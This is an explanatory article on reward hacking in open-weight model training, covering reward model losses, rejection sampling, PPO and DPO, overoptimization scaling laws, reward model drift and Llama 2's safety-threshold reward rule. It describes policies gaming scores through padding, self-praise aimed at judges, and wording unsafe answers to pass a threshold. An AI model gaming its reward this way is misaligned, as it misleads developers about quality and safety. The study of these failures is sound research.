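# Reward hacking disclosures in open-weight model technical reports

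## How reward models are trained and how a language model can exploit them

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its developer usually publishes a technical report with it, covering the training data, architecture, training stages and test results. In one training stage, a second model, called the reward model, scores the language model's answers, because paying people to read every answer would cost too much. The scores only approximate human judgment, so training can raise them without improving the answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Several technical reports mention it, mostly in a sentence or two and often without figures.

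The relevant reports cover five model families. Meta published *Llama 2*, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, in July 2023 and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* in July 2024. Google DeepMind published *Gemma* in March 2024, *Gemma 2* in August 2024 and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* in March 2025. Nvidia published the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* in June 2024. The Allen Institute for AI described Tülu 3 in November 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen team published its Qwen3 report in May 2025. Training methods changed over this period. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, treats the models of late 2024 as the last generation before verifiable rewards became standard. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as comparing an answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Google DeepMind used such checks alongside reward models for Gemma 3.

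A model's developer writes its technical report, decides what to include, and has no duty to report failures. In *Gemma*, for example, Google DeepMind wrote that it had used a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not name or describe it. So if a report doesn't mention reward hacking, readers cannot conclude that none occurred.

### From a human choice to a score

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. Before developers introduce a reward model, the policy has learned to predict text and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Suppose a user asks the policy why Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the developer samples two answers. One explains that Canberra was a compromise because Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital. The other only confirms that Canberra is the capital. An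 annotator prefers the explanation, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair.

Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons for Llama 2. According to Touvron and colleagues, annotators wrote their own prompts, saw answers from two different variants of the model, and also marked how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model that learns from these pairs starts as a copy of a chat model. The developers remove the output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in one that gives a single number, the score r. Training then adjusts the reward model to shrink the following ranking loss on each pair:

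loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the predicted probability that an annotator picks the chosen answer. If the explanation about Canberra scores 1.2 and the bare confirmation 0.4, the gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 in natural logarithms. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −0.8, σ would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. A gap of 3 in the right direction gives a loss of only 0.05, and such a pair has almost no further influence on training.

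The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. For Llama 2, Meta also used the strength of the annotator's preference by subtracting a margin from the gap, with a larger margin for pairs with a clear winner. With a margin of 1, the Canberra pair's loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.80, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling".

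The trained reward model replaces human judgment in the steps that follow, but it often disagrees with people. On Meta's helpfulness test set, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator 63.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Agreement was 80.7 percent on pairs with a significantly better answer and 54.7 percent on the closest pairs. Annotators also disagree with each other more on close pairs, which explains some of the shortfall.

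### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against a reward model of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of reward models into selecting training data, training the policy directly, and ranking answers after deployment. The technical reports mostly cover the first two.

In rejection sampling, the developer samples several answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt.

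Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward model's score directly to update the policy, which is the language model being trained. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then writes the next batch of answers. For Llama 2, Meta ran 200 to 400 such iterations with 512 answers in each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored answers, and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point.

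Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without using a reward model. It uses the same ranking loss but replaces r with an implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy assigns to an answer and the probability a reference copy of the model assigns to it. Training then consists of raising the likelihood of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO, which it found needed less compute for large models and performed better, particularly at following instructions.

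Models trained with DPO can still depend on reward models. Meta used one for Llama 3's rejection sampling. Most of the preference data for Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic, and Nvidia used its own reward model to pick the better answer in a pair. Errors in the reward model's scores can therefore affect the policy even though DPO itself does not use a reward model.

### Why the top-scoring answer tends to be overrated

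A reward model's scores can be right on average, and the highest-scoring answer can still be a misleading choice. For example, when a reward model scores five answers to one prompt, each score contains some error, and nobody observes the answers' true quality.

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| E | 3 | −1 | 2 |

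The errors cancel out, so the average score equals the average quality of 5. The scores also put eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order, about as good as Llama 2's helpfulness reward model on its clearest pairs. Yet rejection sampling keeps B, whose score is two points too high, and discards A, the best answer. An answer can score highest because it is good, overrated, or both, so the top answer's error is more likely to be positive than that of an answer picked at random. Sampling more answers gives more chances for a large positive error. Touvron and colleagues plot the growing gap between the highest and median rewards among up to 100 samples and interpret it as the potential gain from rejection sampling. Since the reward model used to select answers also supplies these scores, part of that gap must be error.

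Even so, B is better than the average answer. Selecting it raised the score by three points and quality by one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the general case. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score times the fraction of the score's variance that comes from quality. If the two variances are equal, the expected gain in quality is half the gain in score. With this kind of error, quality rises less than the score does, but it keeps rising.

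Quality falls only if the reward model's errors follow a pattern. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, and the reward model learned to treat length as a sign of quality. Add a sixth answer, F, which is padded to several pages, has a true quality of 2 and scores 9. Rejection sampling selects F, and quality drops below where it started. If the policy rarely writes answers like F, a small number of samples probably won't include one. PPO is more vulnerable because each update that rewards a slightly longer answer makes the next batch longer, until the policy is writing answers unlike any the annotators compared.

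From here on, reward hacking means gaining a higher reward score without the improvement the score should reflect. Two of B's three extra points fit that definition. Overoptimization is narrower and means training against a reward past the point where further gains in score lower true quality, as in the step from B to F. Usage in the literature varies. Touvron and colleagues describe reward hacking once as inflating the score "despite performing less well" and once as scoring high with the reward model and low with human evaluators, so both descriptions require poor answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, uses a broader definition that requires only a mismatch between true utility and predicted reward. Others use reward hacking and overoptimization interchangeably.

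### The gold and proxy experiment

Practitioners had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it would have meant paying people to judge answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90 percent of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by picking the best of n samples, and tracked the gold score throughout.

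The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened and turned down. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe the gold score well. They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took the square root, d. For best-of-n sampling the gain in gold score is

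R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α setting the early slope and β the strength of the decline. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. PPO gave a similar curve with βd replaced by β log d. The authors had settled on the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted a run with up to 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through the data afterwards.

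Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, as with answer F.

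It is less certain how much of this applies to a commercial training run. The gold model is itself a reward model, so it may share mistakes with the proxies that a person would not make. The design also leaves out the errors that arise because annotators sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Taking the best of 10 to 30 samples, as Meta did for Llama 3, moves the policy by 1.4 to 2.4 units of KL divergence under the 2022 paper's formula, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000. But Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers and repeated the process over several rounds, so one cannot read Llama 3's position directly off the paper's curves.

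*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the result to newer models, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on small Qwen3 models. It varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxies almost as well, and returns diminish steeply under either formula. Using 500 times as much data raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 percent. More annotation therefore lets a developer optimize somewhat further, but the cost of each further gain rises rapidly.

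The same divergence appears when an automatic judge, a language model asked to assess answers, replaces the reward model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies learned to exploit judges biased toward certain wording or toward answers that praise themselves. The judge's reward kept rising while a clean version of the reward stalled or fell. Some of these policies lost little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark for chat models. General benchmarks make up much of the evidence in technical reports that training went well, so readers could miss this kind of exploitation.

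### Four kinds of statement

The reports contain no experiments as controlled as these, and readers can easily mistake a passing remark for a finding. Four kinds of statement in the reports deserve different degrees of trust.

A measured result includes a number and a description of the test, as with the accuracy figures for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. Readers who object to the test can still see how the model performed on it.

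Touvron and colleagues wanted to be sure that their reward model did not diverge from human preferences as they trained against it, so they also checked with a more general reward model trained on public data. They had "not yet observed any such divergence", but they give no scores for the comparison. Readers therefore have to take the developers' word for it and cannot tell how large a divergence they would have noticed.

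For the first Gemma models, Google DeepMind had a more capable model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, partly to tune the training settings and partly to "mitigate reward hacking". This shows that the developers were concerned about reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether the policy had hacked the reward in earlier runs or whether the comparison helped.

Finally, readers can only infer whether some practices are related to reward hacking. Google DeepMind used a reward model for Gemma 2 that was about ten times the size of the policy. *Gemma 2* does not explain the choice of size. It may have been a defence against overoptimization, given what Gao and colleagues found about larger reward models, or Google DeepMind may simply have wanted more accurate scores.

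## Reward model accuracy on newer answers, and retraining in rounds

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Every training run produces such answers, because it changes how the policy writes while the reward model stays the same. A developer can respond by having people compare the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on their choices. Meta did this for Llama 2 because, Touvron and colleagues wrote, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless its training data include answers from the newest version of the policy. They published no figures showing such a decline.

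### The training loop for Llama 2

Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators, who also worked faster with practice. About 45 percent of the comparisons came from the last three batches, so the final data leaned heavily toward answers from later versions. The loop ran as follows:

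1. Annotators compared pairs of answers to their own prompts. After training a new version of the policy, Meta sampled answers from both it and its predecessor, which also gave a direct comparison of the two.
2. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and retrained the reward model on the rest, together with earlier batches and public preference data.
3. The newest policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the best reward model available at the time scored them.
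4. Meta fine-tuned a new version on the highest-scoring answers, starting again from the base model instead of continuing from the last version.
5. The new version supplied answers for the next comparisons.

Meta trained five versions this way, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, roughly one for every three batches. Until V4 it used rejection sampling alone. After that, it trained the resulting model further with PPO before sampling answers for the next round. Meta generated the answers for rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the best ones.

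Adding PPO made the age of the preference data matter more. In rejection sampling, one fixed policy generates all the new answers in a round, and annotators may already have compared answers from that policy. PPO keeps changing the policy within a round, so by the end the reward model is scoring answers from a policy that did not exist when the annotators made their comparisons.

### The evidence for a quick decline

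Touvron and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on "hyper-specialization", where a reward model adapts too closely to the kind of answers it trained on. They cite *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) for this. Its first author, Thomas Scialom, was also a corresponding author for Llama 2.

In the earlier study, Scialom and colleagues trained classifiers called discriminators to estimate the probability that a person wrote a text, and used these estimates, not human preferences between answers, to reward a text generator. They varied the generator's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A discriminator trained on temperature-1 text gave such text an average probability of 0.23 of being human-written. It gave temperature-0 text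 from the same generator 0.76, close to the 0.79 it gave human-written text.

So a discriminator can fail badly on text that differs only in how the generator sampled it. The study also tested text from a different checkpoint of the generator, which is closer to Meta's situation. On temperature-1 text from one epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the average probability rose from 0.23 to 0.31, a much smaller error. However, this test used a newer discriminator to score an older generator's text, while Meta worried about an older reward model scoring a newer policy's answers. The study makes Meta's claim plausible but does not show how fast a preference-based reward model loses accuracy.

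This statement is a precaution with a stated reason, one of the four kinds of statement. The word "can" leaves it unclear whether Meta had seen its own reward models get worse or was acting on earlier research.

### Closer pairs as a rival explanation

If Meta did see accuracy fall from one batch to the next, the cause could have been an outdated reward model or an improved policy. As a policy improves, it writes fewer bad answers, and the two answers in a pair become harder to tell apart. The table below uses Meta's accuracy figures for the helpfulness reward model and two mixes of pairs invented for illustration.

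| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy | Share in an early batch | Share in a late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 40% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 10% | 40% |
| **Accuracy on the whole batch** | | **70.2%** | **61.7%** |

Overall accuracy drops by 8.5 points although the reward model is exactly as good at each kind of pair as before.

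Meta's real batches changed in this direction. Touvron and colleagues report in an appendix that the share of near-ties rose "dramatically" over time while the share of clear preferences fell, which they attribute to the models improving. Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and it deliberately collected longer conversations. Reward scores for both the median and the best answer fell from batch to batch, which the researchers take as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. A simple plot of accuracy by week would have mixed these changes with any effect of the reward model's age.

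Meta could have used its data for a better test by training a reward model on the batches up to a given week, then testing it on the 1,000 held-out comparisons from each later week, with a separate result for each preference rating. Falling accuracy on "significantly better" pairs would have been good evidence that the reward model was going out of date. Meta's published curves show accuracy rising as the reward model trains on more weekly batches. Each batch added both more data and newer data, so the curves can't show how much the newness contributed.

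Which explanation is right matters for reward hacking, because a decline caused entirely by near-ties would be much less worrying than one that also affected clear preferences. When a reward model picks the wrong answer in a near-tie, the policy loses little, because the other answer was hardly better. A mistake on a clear-cut pair can push the policy toward a much worse answer. Touvron and colleagues emphasize that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows mathematically that two reward models with the same average error can push a policy in different directions if they go wrong on different pairs.

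### Why Meta kept older data

Meta also had about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, which it used at first because it had not yet collected enough of its own. It kept some of them later, even though the reward model only had to judge answers from Llama 2-Chat. Meta saw no sign that the public data did harm, and thought it might help the reward model generalize and "prevent reward hacking".

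The public data could help by covering a wider range of answers. It includes posts from online forums and text from other models, some of which may resemble answers that Llama 2-Chat had not yet learned to write. If training then pushed the policy toward such answers, the reward model would already have been trained on similar ones. Weekly collection doesn't offer this protection, because it covers only what the policy has already written. Touvron and colleagues tried many mixtures of the datasets, but they report no experiment on whether the public data reduced reward hacking.

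Older answers were also useful for training the policy. Through V3, Meta fine-tuned each version only on answers sampled from the one before. The models kept improving overall, but the researchers noticed from reading V3's output that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds they added the top-scoring answers from all previous versions. They write that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

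Meta discusses the loss of rhyme as forgetting, in which a neural network loses a skill that its recent training data no longer covers. Reward hacking would have required the reward model to give V3's badly rhymed poems high scores. Meta does not report those scores, so a reward model that gave little weight to rhyme may have played a part. But the remedy fits forgetting better, because Meta describes changing the answers the policy trained on and does not mention changing the reward.

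Scialom and colleagues had already used a similar remedy for the discriminators that supplied their reward. The discriminators did somewhat worse on text from an earlier checkpoint, so they replaced 1 percent of the discriminator's training examples with samples saved from earlier in training. A reward model trained only on the newest answers could also become less accurate if the policy went back to producing older kinds of answers.

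### Six rounds for Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta ran six training rounds, collecting new preferences and fine-tuning data in each. It trained the reward model on all the preference data available at that point. For DPO, it mostly used the latest batches, which contained answers from the best models of the previous rounds. Meta said it did this because these data better matched what the current policy would write.

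The different treatment makes sense because the two methods use preference pairs differently. A reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, and an old pair still shows what people like even if the policy no longer produces such answers. DPO adjusts the policy only through the two answers in the pair, so if the current policy would almost never produce either of them, the update may do little for the answers it does produce.

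Meta also handled near-ties more strictly than before, training both the reward model and the policy only on pairs where the annotator had rated the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better". Llama 2's reward model had agreed with annotators on only 55 to 61 percent of the kinds of pairs Meta now discarded. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen answer to improve it. This gave Meta a third answer ranked above the other two, and therefore a clear preference even when the policy's own answers were similar.

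Meta related its choice of DPO data to the policy's current distribution of answers, and its filtering to the strength of the preferences. It did not describe either as a defence against reward hacking, so that link is an inference. The practices fit the concern Meta expressed for Llama 2, and keeping all the data for the reward model also guards against the kind of forgetting seen in V3.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts and answers

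A few months after Llama 2's release, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI (2023) measured how a reward model's accuracy changes with its input. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they tested a public reward model on pairs of English summaries, the kind of text it was trained on. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

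| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. That supports Meta's focus on collecting new answers, although translating a prompt differs from making it harder. The size of the drop is weak evidence about Llama 2, because a policy in training does not usually switch languages between versions, and machine translation may blur the difference in quality that made an annotator prefer one summary.

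In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words in the answers at random, increasing the share of altered words step by step. The reward model's accuracy fell as the share rose. Its confidence, measured from the gap between its two scores, fell more slowly at first, so the model became overconfident. Confidence dropped to match accuracy only when the answers were heavily garbled. LeVine and colleagues warn that random word changes do not represent any real shift. If the pattern holds for real shifts, a policy would spend much of its RLHF training in the range where the reward model is overconfident, because the policy changes gradually.

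The same study looked for a warning sign that needs no new human labels. It estimated how familiar a pair of answers was using only the reward model's scores for the two answers. For translated answers, this measure ranked an unfamiliar pair as less familiar than an ordinary one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer relying on it would miss many unfamiliar answers, which is a reason to keep paying annotators.

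### Measurements on a changing policy

Later research came closer to Meta's situation by following a policy through training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why more preference data on older answers may not help. A reward model cannot reproduce human judgment perfectly for every possible answer, so training finds the best fit for the answers in its data. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve is wrong for the next, and measuring the first stretch more precisely does not change that. Once the policy writes different answers, a different fit would be better.

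They demonstrated the effect in a toy task where the policy chooses a point on a plane and a very small neural network serves as the reward model. The reward model ranked points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy on pairs of the policy's current choices dropped quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then fell. The drop in accuracy is the decline that Meta described, measured directly but in a task without language. For language models, they report how often the trained policy's answers beat reference answers, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model.

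Their proposed remedy needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old preference pairs but gives each pair a weight:

w = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original policies assign to an answer, so pairs that the current policy is more likely to write count for more. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues raised the win rate, as judged by a much larger reward model, from 62.9 percent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 percent after training the reward model three times. When they used GPT-4.1 nano to label the data and judge the results instead, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

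A more accurate reward model probably did not produce most of this gain. The method also changes the KL penalty so that it limits the distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent, so about two thirds of the improvement came without correcting the reward model. The method also raises the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, so even a pair that has become a million times more likely gets only about 1.4 percent more weight.

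*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) addresses the same problem by adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers during PPO. The true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model. This is again a result about the policy. It is consistent with the fixed reward model becoming outdated, but it doesn't measure how outdated the model was.

In one recent experiment, the reward did not deteriorate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a judge to estimate the probability that an answer was correct, and trained a small Qwen3 model on those estimates for 100 steps. The researchers checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key that the judge had not seen. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy never learned to make the judge overestimate its accuracy. The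 answers got longer, but the judge did not give them higher rewards for their length.

Llama 2 gives no measurement of this sort to support its claim. This one shows that a quick decline in accuracy is not inevitable, but the run was short and the questions had known answers. A policy has fewer ways to exploit a judge that can identify correct answers than one that has to predict which of two essays people would enjoy more.

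Results on open-ended tasks were less reassuring. *EvoRS* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking in writing tasks became more common as training went on, whether the scoring criteria were fixed or changed during training. They stayed rarer when the researchers' system revised the reward after examining the policy's new answers. On the role-play benchmark CoSER, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 64.5 before training and 66.4 after training with the revised reward. After training with one of the comparison methods, it scored 62.0, lower than before training.

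### How much retraining helps

Touvron and colleagues suspected that their repeated updates helped keep the reward model in line with human preferences. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated updates in a controlled setting in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in the gold and proxy experiment, a large reward model replaced human annotators. This gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it.

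The most informative comparison for Meta's claim is between the first reward model and later ones trained on the same amount of data, all from the newest round. With the first reward model, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. With the later ones, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Newer answers therefore helped even without more data, which Llama 2's published curves could not show. However, a single round of rejection sampling moves the policy far less than that, so this result applies mainly to PPO.

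*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) provides similar evidence with a stronger reward model. Feedback based on the current policy's answers improved the reward model across six benchmarks, while further training on a fixed set of preferences helped only marginally. The system generated that feedback itself, without new human labels, and the benchmarks did not consist of the policy's own answers.

Wolf and colleagues got the highest gold scores when they trained each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far, as Meta did for Llama 3. Most of the benefit of keeping older data disappeared when they sampled from all rounds but held the total size constant, so in this experiment the benefit came largely from having more data. The compute needed to train on all the data also grows with each round.

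The most reliable approach was to start each new policy from the original fine-tuned model, much as Meta started each version of Llama 2-Chat from the base model again. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. It began the new round with the behaviors it had learned for exploiting the old reward model, and its answers were less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to reinforce.

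The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design the researchers tried. Within each round, the proxy's scores at first followed the gold model's more closely, then diverged again as the policy moved further from the answers in the latest preference data.

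## Separate reward models and separate scores

Retraining updates a reward model on the policy's latest answers, but a single score still has to combine everything people want from an answer. If a user asks how to make a bomb, detailed instructions are helpful in a narrow sense but unsafe. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, while Nvidia trained one reward model for Nemotron-4 340B that gives each answer five scores.

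### Two reward models for Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues say they trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because earlier research had found that the two goals sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one model to judge both well. A single model would have to work out which answer was better and also whether the prompt was an attempt to provoke an unsafe answer. The researchers mention reward hacking when discussing public preference data and the KL penalty, but not when explaining the two reward models, so any link between reward hacking and the use of two models is the reader's inference.

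Meta collected the safety data separately. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and chose the safer of two answers. Meta also recorded which answers were safe. In 18 percent of the pairs, only the preferred answer was safe. Both were safe in 47 percent, and neither was in 35 percent. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer.

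Each reward model also trained on some of the other's data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, with equal parts of other data sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets. The safety model used all of Meta's safety comparisons and a public harmlessness dataset from Anthropic, plus 10 percent helpfulness data. Meta found that this 10 percent particularly helped on pairs with two safe answers, which have to be ranked on something other than safety. Meta then tested both models on helpfulness and safety comparisons.

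| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness, one answer significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Safety, one answer significantly better | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each reward model did best on its own kind of pair, which Touvron and colleagues suggest may be due to tension between the two goals. But the safety model was 7 points worse than the helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs, while the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points worse on safety pairs. The training data could explain this difference, since the helpfulness model saw many safety comparisons and the safety model saw few helpfulness ones. Meta published no comparison of the two models with a single model trained for both goals, which it would have needed to show that one model could not do both jobs.

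The evidence for a separate safety model is stronger on clear-cut pairs, where it made errors on 5.7 percent and the helpfulness model on 10.1 percent. Meta also added a term to the safety model's training loss that taught it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised its accuracy on all safety pairs from 63.7 to 64.5 percent, which accounts for about half of its lead over the helpfulness model on those pairs.

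The term had a larger effect on the absolute scores. Both reward models convert their scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent. The ranking loss alone gives scores no absolute meaning, but Meta needed a fixed cut-off for the next step.

### How Meta combined the two scores

PPO needs a single reward for each answer. Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers, and then computed the reward from the safety score S and the helpfulness score H:

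score = S, if the prompt has a tag or S is below 0.15

score = H, otherwise

reward = whiten(log(score / (1 − score)))

The logarithm in the last line is the logit, which undoes the conversion to a 0-to-1 scale. Whitening normally means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta found these steps important for stable training and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

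Touvron and colleagues give two examples of answers that the reward models score very differently. One explains how the organizers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The other refuses to help a user sell customers cars that don't run, and scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. The table below shows the results of applying Meta's rule to these scores, with and without a tag on the prompt. The calculations use invented values for the average logit (1) and standard deviation (2).

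| Answer | Tag on prompt | Score used | Logit | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi explanation | Yes | 0.21 (safety) | −1.32 | −1.16 |
| Ponzi explanation | No | 0.98 (helpfulness) | 3.89 | 1.45 |
| Refusal about the cars | Yes | 0.95 (safety) | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Refusal about the cars | No | 0.20 (helpfulness) | −1.39 | −1.19 |

With tags on both prompts, PPO would discourage the Ponzi explanation and encourage the refusal. Without tags, it would do the reverse, because both safety scores are above 0.15. A plain average of safety and helpfulness could not replace Meta's rule, because it gives the two answers almost the same score, 0.60 and 0.58. On a tagged prompt, the rule prevents high helpfulness from making up for poor safety.

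The logit also affects how strongly PPO reinforces answers that already score well. Raising a score from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the logit, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. The policy can therefore still gain a lot of reward near the top of the scale, where small errors in the reward model's score matter most.

### Unsafe answers above the threshold

At the threshold of 0.15, Meta measured a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test set. This means that 89 percent of the answers scoring below the threshold were unsafe, and that the threshold missed 45 percent of all unsafe answers.

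About 440 of every 1,000 answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold would flag 242 of the 440 unsafe answers and miss 198. It would also flag about 30 of the 560 safe answers. A threshold of 0.5 would flag about 398 of the unsafe answers, but Meta does not report how many safe ones it would flag.

Missing an unsafe answer matters only on untagged prompts. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.21 still gets a low reward if the prompt is tagged. Without a tag, the helpfulness model alone determines the reward, and it may well score the unsafe answer higher for being more detailed. The protection therefore depends heavily on how well Meta tagged its prompts, and Meta gives no figures for that.

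Precision would probably be much lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe answers are rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe and the safety model makes errors at the same rates as before. The threshold would flag 55 unsafe answers and about 530 safe ones. Safe answers to everyday questions probably get higher safety scores than safe answers to provocative ones, so the actual number of false alarms should be smaller. Still, each false alarm gives a low reward to a harmless answer, which could teach the policy to avoid topics that only sound dangerous.

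The rule also creates a sudden jump in the reward. On a prompt without a tag, an answer with scores of 0.14 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness has a logit of −1.82. If a small wording change raises its safety score to 0.16, the rule uses the helpfulness score instead, and the logit becomes 3.89. PPO could therefore teach the policy to word unsafe answers so that they score just above the threshold, though Meta reports no such behavior.

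In some cases the rule even ranks an unsafe answer above a safe one. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 has a logit of −2.94, lower than that of the unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14. This happens because the rule treats a score of 0.14 as equally good whether it measures safety or helpfulness. Meta checked the scores against human ratings on a seven-point scale and found both reward models well calibrated overall. That supports reading each score on its own, but it doesn't show that equal scores from the two models are equally desirable.

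### Choosing a reward model for each prompt

The Chinese company DeepSeek later used a simpler rule for its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to a helpfulness or safety dataset, which determined which reward applied. This works like Meta's tags without the threshold, so the policy can't gain from a sudden jump. But an answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset gets only the helpfulness reward, even if the answer is unsafe.

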